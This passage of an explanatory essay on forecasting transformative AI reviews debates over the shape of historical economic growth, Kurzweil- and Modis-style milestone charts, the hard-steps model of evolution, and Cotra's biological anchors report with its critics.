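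He also questioned why anyone would start by expecting three eras. That expectation comes from the common impression that farming and industry were revolutions, and the impression depends on the same poor record that Garfinkel rejects as evidence for smooth acceleration. Garfinkel answered that historians rely on much more than estimates of world output, though he agreed that their evidence is also poor.

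The data after 1500 are better, and Christiano thought they favoured smooth acceleration. *Phase transitions and AGI* puts the growth of British output at 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, 2% from then until the early 1900s, and more than 3% at times later in the twentieth century. Even at 0.6% a year, output doubles in little more than a century, whereas in earlier farming societies doubling took over a thousand years. Because of these figures, the debate's main defender of jumps conceded that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

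Garfinkel found the period less decisive because a transition that takes several centuries also produces steadily rising growth, and because American crops such as maize and potatoes gave population an unusual boost just as the period began. But a jump that can last four hundred years and take any shape is very hard to distinguish from a smooth curve. Christiano responded that each such allowance makes the theory of jumps less able to rule out another acceleration soon.

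In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman questioned which value of the exponent *B* to test. Much of Garfinkel's paper tests Kremer's claim that *B* = 1, but growth explodes for any *B* above zero, including Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that whether *B* is above zero is the more important question. Garfinkel's regression up to 1700 does little to answer it, because its range for *B* runs from below zero almost to Roodman's estimate.

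Roodman also argued that forecasters need to specify a model's errors as well as its curve. If they say only that output equals a curve plus an error, any curve fits, because the error can be whatever is left over. The usual statistical tests assume that errors are independent of each other, but a wrong curve tends to miss in the same direction for long stretches. An S-curve that flattens in 1950, for example, will be too low in every later decade. Kremer had checked for this. Hanson had not, and he reported that his main errors came from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Errors that last so long are unlikely to be independent, so his 1.7% is weaker evidence than it seems. Roodman's own tests showed that his errors also run in the same direction for decades at a time.

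Roodman accepted that growth may well have come in episodes, and that these episodes may all be over. His remaining objection was that nobody has a simple theory of why they happen. Hanson suggested that a faster mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size. This is more sensible than a literal reading of his formula, in which the industrial economy already existed two million years ago and has doubled every 6.3 years since, from a starting size with about 95,000 zeros after the decimal point.

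Growth by jumps can also lead to an explosion. Suppose each mode lasts for ten doublings and is 150 times faster than the one before. The industrial mode then lasts 63 years, the next mode five months, the one after that a day, and the next about ten minutes. Even an endless series of these modes would take a finite time, so output still reaches infinity by a fixed date. Hanson thought an endless series unreasonable and asked only whether there might be one more mode. Garfinkel thought that, on a simple extrapolation, two past jumps would make a third more likely than not. Whether past growth was smooth or came in jumps therefore affects the date and speed of another acceleration more than whether to take the possibility seriously.

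### A century and a half or ten thousand years?

Extrapolating from the last 150 years gives growth of 2–3% a year, while extrapolating from the last ten thousand gives explosive growth. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gave some weight to both periods. He favoured the shorter one for the next few years because its data are better and more recent, but gave more weight to the longer one for forecasts further ahead because it shows that growth rates can change a great deal. Growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and then a few centuries to reach 3%.

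To test how much the starting date matters, Davidson refitted Roodman's model to shorter and shorter stretches of history. The model gave more than a 50% chance of growth above 30% a year by 2100 when the data began in 1300 or earlier, but not when they began in 1600 or later. The forecast for this century therefore depends on whether the late Middle Ages belong in the sample, and he acknowledged that the figures before 1500 are very unreliable.

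The shorter window has problems too. Davidson described a survey in which experts expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. Before answering, they were shown growth figures for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about the longer record, which in effect limited them to the shorter window. The recent trend is also disputed. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, tends to rise by a constant amount instead of a constant percentage, so its growth rate falls over time.

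People also disagree about how to weight the evidence. If growth rates change at random times, every century should count equally, and the sixty-odd years since 1960 are a tiny part of the record. Christiano instead expected growth rates to change once every few doublings of output. On Roodman's figures, output has doubled about fifteen and a half times since 10,000 BCE, including three times since 1960. Weighting by doublings therefore makes the years since 1960 about a fifth of the evidence, and they show no acceleration. Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of continued stagnation to account for this.

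Davidson preferred to explain why the trend changed. He argued that a feedback loop between population and ideas sped up growth until about 1880, when falling fertility in rich countries broke the loop. This explains both records, but it also means the long window is a poor guide to the future unless something restores the loop, such as AI that can replace workers.

This is also why he doubted that Roodman's model could predict when AI will arrive. The model assumes that the old loop still works, so its date for the explosion doesn't depend on whether the technology that would restart the loop exists. A forecaster who uses that date to predict AI is therefore assuming what they are trying to predict.

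Davidson also built a version of the model that starts from actual recent growth instead of the much higher rate on Roodman's curve. This moved the median year for 30% growth from 2043 to 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. Giving less weight to ancient data moved the median to about 2090. He would add roughly thirty years to the 2082 date if AI able to speed up growth were still thirty years away. He put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10% in the main report and at about 30% in an appendix. He would trust a forecast somewhere between his model and Roodman's if AI could replace workers. Otherwise, he would expect growth to continue slowly.

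### Signs of an approaching acceleration

Other economic data might show an acceleration in growth before GWP does. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, devised seven tests of whether information technology will drive a growth explosion, based on changes in productivity, wages, the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and the price and quantity of capital. According to Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, five of the tests showed no movement towards an explosion in American data. The other two showed movement so slow that extrapolating it gives a date around 2100. Data on the information technology sector alone were slightly more favourable, but still didn't suggest an explosion within a few decades.

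Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative, and his data stop in the early 2010s, before most of the recent progress in AI. Davidson lowered his probability of a growth explosion before 2040 because of the tests, but he hardly changed it for 2050 to 2100, since nobody knows how much warning the tests would give. Under Hanson's model, they might give very little.

Better historical data could still help to separate the models, especially a reliable population figure for AD 1 and regional series showing whether growth sped up between 5000 BC and 1500. Evidence about growth before farming would also help. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicted that foragers' abilities grew at a fairly steady rate, apart from temporary disasters, whereas a hyperbola requires growth to have sped up then too. Christiano agreed that zero growth before farming would count against smooth acceleration.

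*Phase transitions and AGI* discusses a fairer way to compare the models using existing data. At hundred-year intervals in the historical record, each model would be fitted only to earlier data and scored on its forecast for the next century. Christiano's side expected the hyperbola to forecast best, and the other side thought this possible, but neither had run the test.

Future growth would be the clearest evidence for telling the models apart. On Roodman's curve, growth takes about two decades to climb from 6.5% to 30% a year. Hanson expects the shift to an economy that doubles every month or faster to take at most five years. If the industrial revolution was a one-off, growth will stay near 3% a year or decline, but a few more decades of such growth would not rule out a later jump.

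## Do evolutionary milestones form a trend that can be extended?

Hanson extended his growth record to before the first humans by using the size of animal brains. Other forecasters plot events instead of quantities, which lets them go back further, to the first cells or the origin of the Milky Way. The best-known such chart is *Countdown to Singularity*, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The Singularity is Kurzweil's name for a time, which he expected in 2045, when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life beyond recognition.

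Each point on the chart is an event. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it was until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. About two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first cells with nuclei, but only about fifty years passed between the first aeroplanes and the discovery of DNA's structure.

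Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) asked why the Singularity was still forty years away if the line had already reached the present. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes. He was right, because an axis that counts years before the present can't show future dates, but this means the date 2045 can't come from the chart.

### Fitting a date to the milestones

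One version of Kurzweil's chart uses milestones collected by the physicist Theodore Modis. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, pooled 13 lists of major events, including Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" and a list from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He grouped their 302 dates into 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and then assumed that all milestones were about equally important. This gives

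complexity added = constant / time to next milestone

This formula calculates complexity from the dates alone. On Modis's dates, 220 million years passed between the Cambrian explosion of animal life and the next milestone, but 45 years passed between the milestone of about 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) and the next. The formula therefore implies that the 1950 milestone added nearly five million times as much complexity as the Cambrian explosion.

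Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the result. If the trend was exponential, the next gaps between milestones would be about 13, 6 and 3 years, and all remaining milestones would occur by 2026. If it was an S-curve, the rate of change had peaked around 1990 and the next gap would be 38 years. The S-curve fitted somewhat better, and Modis also preferred it on common-sense grounds.

Twenty years later, in an update to the 2002 article, Modis noted that the exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The S-curve predicted the next one around 2033. But *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) already counts AI as a milestone, about as important as the Internet, and predicts the next around 2050. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) still predicts a slowdown. Because Modis chooses what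 counts as a milestone, his own judgment determines whether his forecasts have come true.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned the gaps into a rate by dividing one by the number of years to the next milestone. For Modis's list, the best fit was

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

where *t* is the date. This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029. A separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, gave almost the same curve, with infinity in 2027. Both curves accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the rate. Panov's own calculation had given 2004, and the historian Henry Adams, who tried something similar in 1909, got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another.

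Korotayev interpreted the 2029 date as a sign that a long acceleration was ending, not that technology would explode. He reasoned that von Foerster's population curve has the same shape and almost the same date, and population growth left that curve in the early 1970s. Korotayev and Modis therefore saw evidence of a slowdown in much the same milestones that Kurzweil took as evidence of a coming explosion.

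### Why the points fall on a line

Suppose someone chooses events so that each is half as far in the past as the one before. The table shows the dates for lists made in 1600 and 2000.

| Years before the list was made | Years to next event | Date (list made in 1600) | Date (list made in 2000) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 800 | 400 | 800 | 1200 |
| 400 | 200 | 1200 | 1600 |
| 200 | 100 | 1400 | 1800 |
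| 100 | 50 | 1500 | 1900 |
| 50 | 25 | 1550 | 1950 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 1575 | 1975 |

The time to the next event is half the time before the present, so the points fall on a straight line in Kurzweil's type of chart. The rate of events is 2 divided by the number of years before the present, which is almost exactly Korotayev's formula. For the list made in 1600, the rate is 2 / (1600 − t), which implies a singularity in 1600.

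The same pattern holds for spacings other than halving. If each event is *r* times closer to the present than the last, the rate is r/(r − 1) divided by the years before the present, so a different *r* changes only the numerator. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) derived this result for any events spaced evenly on a logarithmic timeline. The technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly argued on his blog, The Technium, that a chart of this kind puts the singularity at about "now" whenever someone draws it.

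The close fit is also less impressive than it sounds. When two events have both already happened, the gap between them can't be longer than the time since the first, so only old events can be followed by very long gaps. The milestones range from ten billion years ago to five years ago, and on a logarithmic scale that wide, an error of a factor of two in a gap barely moves a point. When *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* plotted the same data on ordinary axes, a straight line accounted for only about 70% of the variation.

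The date of the singularity depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. Moving it from 2029 to 2059 changes its distance from the Cambrian explosion by less than one part in ten million, so the ancient events can't help choose between those dates. If the factor of 2.054 is rounded to 2, the gap between the milestones of 1900 and 1950 gives a singularity in 2000, while the gap between those of 1950 and 1995 gives 2040. These recent milestones also have the least independent support. Of the twelve lists Modis took from other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, so he added a list of his own.

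### Memory, records and independent lists

People listing great events have reason to space them roughly like this, because they know more about recent events and care more about them. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* suggests that someone living in 1600 would have named as many great events from the sixteenth century as people now name from the twentieth. A modern list might include only the Reformation from the sixteenth century. Written records and fossils also become scarcer with age, so some old events are missing because nobody knows about them.

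Modis's method may have made the spacing more regular. He sorted the dates into time intervals that grew logarithmically towards the past, and chose the intervals so that each contained one cluster of dates. He also observed that physicists tend to produce lists concentrated on the early universe. The milestones on such a list would get further apart towards the present. Korotayev (2024) also finds, in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, that cosmic evolution slowed for several billion years after the Big Bang.

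The usual defence of the trend is that many independent lists of milestones show the same pattern. Kurzweil plotted events from fifteen sources to answer the charge that he had picked convenient ones. Korotayev seriously doubted the lists by Modis and Panov until he compared them. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's work, and they shared no sources. Only one event, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both lists.

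This is good evidence that neither author chose events to copy the other's curve, but it doesn't rule out a habit they shared, such as including more events the closer they got to the present. The differences between the lists make a shared habit more plausible, because if two people choose largely different events and still get the same curve, the curve may come more from how people make lists than from the events themselves.

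Korotayev also proposed an explanation for the acceleration. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin showing that, during human history, world population grew roughly 2.5- to 2.8-fold between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. If more people make more discoveries, as Kremer argued, revolutions should come faster as population grows. This is plausible for the last ten thousand years, but it means the milestones follow the same trend as population growth, which stopped accelerating half a century ago.

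Some of the acceleration is surely real. Life consisted only of microbes for roughly three billion years, and our better memory of recent events doesn't explain that. But the charts can't show how fast change is accelerating now, or when it might become explosive.

### Evolution as evidence of difficulty

Evolution might still show how hard intelligence is to create. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, human engineers could probably do it too, and before very long.

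Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that an *observer selection effect* weakens this argument. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, because otherwise nobody would be there to look. The fact that humans evolved is therefore poor evidence that evolving them was easy.

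In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had taken about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. There was no obvious reason for the time humans took to evolve to be similar to the Sun's lifetime, since one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, humans should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so it evolves in time on only a few lucky planets.

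In Carter's *hard-steps model*, evolution must pass through several steps in order, each of which would on average take longer than the planet stays habitable. Suppose a single hard step has a tiny probability λ of happening in any given year. Its chance of happening by year *t* is about λt, and its chance of happening before the planet becomes uninhabitable in year *T* is about λT. On the lucky planets where it happens in time, the chance that it has happened by year *t* is therefore

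λt / λT = t/T

For *n* hard steps in a habitable period of *T* years, the chance that all have happened by year *t* is (t/T)^n. On average, the steps are evenly spaced, and the last happens n/(n + 1) of the way through the period. Carter took *T* to be ten billion years, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later models of the Earth's climate reduced *T* to five or six billion years. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) says that this allows for three to six steps.

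The probability λ cancels out of the formula, so on a lucky planet, a step that takes a hundred billion years on average would happen at about the same time as one that takes a trillion times longer. We can use the timing as evidence that some steps were hard, but not to estimate how hard they were.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used the dates of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Before looking at the dates, they assumed each transition's average waiting time was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude, up to ten billion billion years. In a version with three transitions, this assumption gave a 27% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. Accounting for the dates lowered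 that probability to below 1%.

That result depends partly on the longest waiting time they allowed, which we can't check against the fossil record. But even a drastically lower limit of about 40 billion years would give only a 10% probability that intelligence has more than a one-in-ten chance of evolving in time.

### Luck or oxygen?

Carter could think of no reason why intelligence would have been delayed if it was easy to evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) proposed a reason in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The atmosphere has had enough oxygen for humans for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. If oxygen takes billions of years to build up, humans would have appeared late even if every biological step was likely.

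Supporters of the model also argue that the steps must have been hard because each happened only once. Mills and colleagues replied that other lineages may have taken the same step and then died out, or that the first to succeed may have prevented others from doing so. Complex cells, for example, seemed to have acquired photosynthesis from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Biologists then found that *Paulinella*, a genus of amoebae, had done so separately around a hundred million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species in the genus are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, scientists would probably never have discovered this second case.

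Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version in which the last two transitions had to wait for oxygen. That version made fast evolution more plausible, but still gave a probability of over 60% that intelligence has less than one chance in a trillion of evolving in time. Watson added environmental delays to the model and still found two or three hard steps. Telescopes may help settle the matter, because Watson expects oxygen-rich atmospheres like Earth's to be very rare on other planets, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

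The trend also depends heavily on which milestones are chosen. The five most popular candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. Evolution moves at a fairly steady pace on this list, while on Modis's list it accelerates enormously over the same four billion years. But the steady pace is weak evidence for the hard-steps model, because some of its supporters choose candidates partly for being well spaced.

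### What evolution can still say about AI

Even if intelligent life is extremely rare, AI might be easy to build. An engineer doesn't have to create life or invent the complex cell, because computers run on electricity. A hard step matters for AI only if it was part of the evolution of intelligence itself.

Other animals provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Humans could have evolved on a planet without clever octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't guarantee that people will find any. Shulman noted in a set of slides that octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved their intelligence from a common ancestor resembling a flatworm. Evolving crow-level intelligence from that ancestor therefore seems relatively easy. There may still have been a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans, or the ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually promising nervous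 system.

Several hard steps are much less likely to have occurred between apes and humans. Hard steps should usually be hundreds of millions of years apart, but the human and chimpanzee lines separated only about five million years ago.

How much this should change a forecast depends partly on what people can infer from their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. On one view, the *self-indication assumption*, people should favour theories on which more observers exist. Other things being equal, a universe with ten billion civilisations would then be a billion times more likely than one with ten, so intelligence would probably be easy to evolve. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption would undermine their result, but object that it would also support almost any strange theory with enough observers.

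Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, without this assumption, intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many of the ways it could be hard, so they thought evolution should still make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible. The selection effect also doesn't change the fact that a physical object, the brain, can be intelligent. None of this implies a date for AI. To predict one, forecasters have to estimate something they can compare with computers, such as the amount of computation that evolution performed.

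## Can brains and evolution tell us how much computing AI needs?

Moravec also estimated the brain's computing power in instructions per second. In the late 1990s he compared the retina with computer-vision programs that did much the same job, such as detecting edges and movement, and worked out roughly how many instructions a second a computer would need to match it. He then scaled this figure up by weight to the whole brain and got about 10^14 instructions a second, a speed he expected cheap computers to reach in the 2020s. Kurzweil's figure was a hundred times higher, but he too expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in the early 2020s.

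In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra recalled that forecasts like these mostly put AGI between 2010 and 2030. She thought they were too early because they accounted for the computer but not for what it takes to find the program. A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right software to do anything intelligent. Developers now find software by *training* a neural network. The network starts in a random state, and a procedure adjusts it slightly after each of an enormous number of examples. This takes vastly more computation than running the finished network.

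Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimates how much computation that search would take. A *biological anchor* is an estimate of the computation AI needs, based on brains, lifetimes, genomes or evolution. She released the report in September 2020 with a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that many of the numbers were still changing.

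Filan asked Cotra why she hadn't extrapolated from AI's past progress. She answered that nobody agrees on how to measure it. One scale might be the share of jobs AI can automate, from 0.1% to 1% to 10%. Others might compare AI to a bee, then a fish, then a bird, or to a baby, then a toddler, then a schoolchild. Each scale implies a different date, and she found that people who picked one were usually too confident in it. Computation at least has a unit of measurement, but the human brain is the only member of her reference class because it is the only known example of the intelligence she wanted to predict.

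### Six anchors

The estimates all start from an estimate of the brain's computing speed, which Cotra took from her colleague Joe Carlsmith. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, fires about once a second, and Carlsmith's central estimate counts each firing as one to ten operations. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so neurons add little unless each does more than a thousand times as much work as a synapse. The total is about 10^15 FLOP a second. Carlsmith looked for computation missing from this total, consulted experts, and found most of the candidates implausible, though many people suspect that such a complicated organ must do more.

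Comparisons with smaller brains provide a rough check. On Cotra's conversion, large AI models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was slightly smaller than a mouse's. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, describes a comparison by an intern, Guille Costa, who concluded that AI could probably do the most impressive things that bees do. But similar size doesn't mean similar abilities, since GPT-3 could write an essay and a mouse can't.

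The *lifetime anchor*, which gives the lowest estimate, starts from the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second for 30 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3's training used about 10^23, so if AI could learn as efficiently as a child, a training run ten times larger might have been enough to produce transformative AI. Cotra doubted this because machine-learning models had always needed longer than people to learn a task. She also thought that if transformative AI took so little computing, someone would probably have built it already. Her adjusted median for this anchor was 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the raw figure.

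The evolution anchor gives the highest estimate of the computing needed. Children learn quickly partly because their brains are the product of more than a billion years of evolution. Cotra counted 1.2 billion years since the first neurons, with about 10^21 animals alive at any time, and assumed that the average animal had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. At a few thousand operations a second per animal, the total is about 10^41 FLOP.

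Three *neural network anchors* lie between these extremes and carry most of the weight. They assume a model that does ten times as much computation per second of thought as a brain, or 10^16 FLOP. Cotra reasoned that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which saves a factor of ten, but that engineers' designs are perhaps a hundred times worse than nature's. The cost of training is then

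training FLOP = FLOP per second of thought × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points comes from *scaling laws*, which are patterns in how much data a network needs as it grows. Researchers had measured these on language models with up to 175 billion adjustable values, or parameters, so Cotra had to extend them to much larger networks.

The length of a data point was harder to settle. A language model predicts a word and immediately learns whether it was right. A model that plays StarCraft, a strategy game, may have to wait ten minutes to learn whether it has won. Cotra called this wait the *effective horizon length*. She considered three ranges:

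- The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes.
- The medium horizon runs from 17 minutes to about 12 days.
- The long horizon runs from 12 days to about 32 years, long enough for an animal to grow up and reproduce.

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the medium horizon range is about 30,000 seconds, or a working day. With 10^14 data points, the formula gives 10^16 × 30,000 × 10^14, which is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Moving up or down one horizon range changes the result by a factor of about a thousand.

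The last is the *genome anchor*. It assumes a model that computes as much as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It also assumes that each training data point lasts years. Cotra gave it little weight because nobody builds models like that.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide by a research group that tracks AI trends, gives these medians and weights:

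| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the full distribution spans about 22. Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise and had drawn most of the criticism. She found that weighting the anchors equally, or using only the neural network anchors, gave a similar median date. But equal weights gave quite different chances of AI within five or ten years, and Open Philanthropy was more interested in early dates than late ones.

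Cotra also lowered the probability of any computing requirement that was already affordable. She thought someone would almost certainly have trained a transformative model already if it cost only $1 million, but did not lean either way if it cost $30 billion. People who expected transformative AI within five years complained that this adjustment nearly ruled out their view in advance, and Cotra partly agreed.

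### From a requirement to a year

The next step was to project how much computation the best-funded project could afford. Cotra combined three trends:

- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and falls by at most a further factor of a million. Prices had fallen by a factor of a trillion in the previous 75 years, and she guessed that the next 80 would bring half as many orders of magnitude.
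- Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Cotra limited the total gain to a factor of a hundred for the cheapest anchors and a hundred thousand for evolution.

For example, Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks lasting days, weeks or months would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. If computing prices halve every two and a half years and better algorithms halve the computing needed every two years, the cost falls by nearly half each year, to about $600 billion in 2044. A budget of $1 billion in 2025 that doubles every two years reaches about $700 billion by then, so the training run first becomes affordable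 in about 2044.

Cotra's model did this for the whole range of requirements. It gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. More conservative inputs moved the median to 2090 and more aggressive inputs moved it to 2040, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

During the interview with Filan, she changed some inputs in her spreadsheet. Assuming that spending doubled every year instead of every two and a half years raised the chance by 2036 from 20% to 25%. Removing algorithmic progress lowered it to 12%. Algorithmic progress therefore mattered more than most inputs. She tested only slower progress, but the true rate turned out to be much faster than she had assumed.

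A training run can be affordable but take too long to finish. Filan pointed out that 10^30 FLOP would take centuries on a computer that does 10^20 a second. Cotra replied that developers can process many examples at once, for instance 100 million in a thousand steps of 100,000 each. She was less sure that this would work in the evolution or long-horizon cases, where each step may take years.

### Does a brain's computation matter to a machine?

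Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of danger from advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in a dialogue he published in 2021. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how many operations one uses is almost no help in estimating how many the other needs. He also expected developers to find new methods rather than spend decades scaling up those of 2020.

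One of his examples, which Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) discusses, is the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every three years or so, ten years of progress cuts it by a factor of roughly 8 to 16. Someone in 2006 with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power should then have been able to build a Go program just as good. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, and extra computers wouldn't have made up for what they didn't know.

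Cotra's answer depends on her explicit assumption that if researchers suddenly had some amount of computation within the biological range, they could work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. Someone who gives that assumption a 10% chance can't get more than about a 10% chance of transformative AI this century from her model. The Go example is a good reason to doubt the assumption over short periods, but a weaker one over several decades, because researchers with plentiful computation can also use it to look for better methods.

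Since 2020, computation and capability have risen together fairly smoothly. Alexander's 2026 review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict has appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disagrees, pointing to *test-time compute*, which means letting a model compute for longer before it answers. GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier models in the series each used about a hundred times as much as their predecessor. One reader replied that long answers soon cost more than hiring people, so test-time compute brought a large one-off gain and did not replace training. Either way, part of the recent progress came from a source that Cotra's model did not include.

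People also disagree about averaging the anchors. The evolution anchor's 10^41 comes almost entirely from worms, whose computation has little obvious connection to how humans became intelligent. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that averaging removes random error but doesn't help if the method of choosing anchors is unsound. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, Roodman's main criticism of a draft he reviewed in April 2020 was also about its "ecumenical" approach.

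Averaging several anchors protects against one wrong guess about horizon length. But it can't show whether any brain-based estimate is the right kind to use, because the neural network anchors and the genome anchor all share the assumption of a brain-sized model.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's blog, found a related weakness in how Cotra adjusted for engineers' designs being worse than nature's. She had drawn on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, he pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence of how good AI algorithms were in 2020. Cotra had recognised part of this problem in the interview with Filan, where she said she had made her range wide enough to cover about ten years of algorithmic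 progress in either direction.

### Which inputs decide the date?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model's complexity hid how few inputs mattered. He wrote that Cotra's forecast mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue, with computation getting cheaper at its historical rate. Even repeating evolution would become affordable if that continued for enough decades. Alexander replies that a model can depend on an assumption and still yield useful results from it. But he credits Nostalgebraist with noticing, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper.

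A simple formula makes the point clearer. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year,

years to wait = orders of magnitude still needed / log10(growth factor)

*Effective compute* is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the forecast date by only about five years. Over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, an annual growth factor that is wrong by a factor of three moves the date by ten years.

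Cotra put most of her uncertainty into the anchors. She gave the computation requirement a probability distribution, but assumed a single path each for prices, spending and algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said in 2022 that this made the model overconfident. He also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

Karnofsky offered a different defence. He agreed with most of the criticisms, including that nobody would build transformative AI by the brute-force method in the report. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the report is still useful for ruling out extreme views:

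| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% |

If Cotra's projections are right, by 2060 developers could afford nearly any training run that anyone has suggested might be necessary. They would also have had forty years to solve problems other than computation. Someone who gives transformative AI less than a 25% chance by then would need to explain what else they expect to prevent it.

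This argument works better against very late dates than against very early ones. The cost of a brute-force method can suggest that AI shouldn't arrive long after the method becomes affordable, but someone could find a cheaper method first. Karnofsky acknowledged that a breakthrough could bring AI much sooner, but he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of AI by 2036 above 50%. In February 2026, Alexander described forecasts as usually ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so many forecasters had moved to the early dates that Karnofsky found hardest to defend.

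The late bounds aren't entirely secure either. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that Cotra counted the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their world, which evolution didn't have to do. Because of the observer selection effect, the count also covers only a history that produced humans, which may have been unusually lucky.

### An error in the growth rate

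In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 and gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030.

In January 2023, Davidson released a *compute-centric model* that kept Cotra's approach and added a feedback loop in which AI that can do some AI research speeds up the next improvement. In his example, developers spend four months training an AGI with 10^32 FLOP. A tenth of the same computers can then run about 100 million copies of it, if each copy needs 10^16 FLOP a second. If doubling the efficiency of algorithms takes four million researcher-years by then, the copies could do it in weeks.

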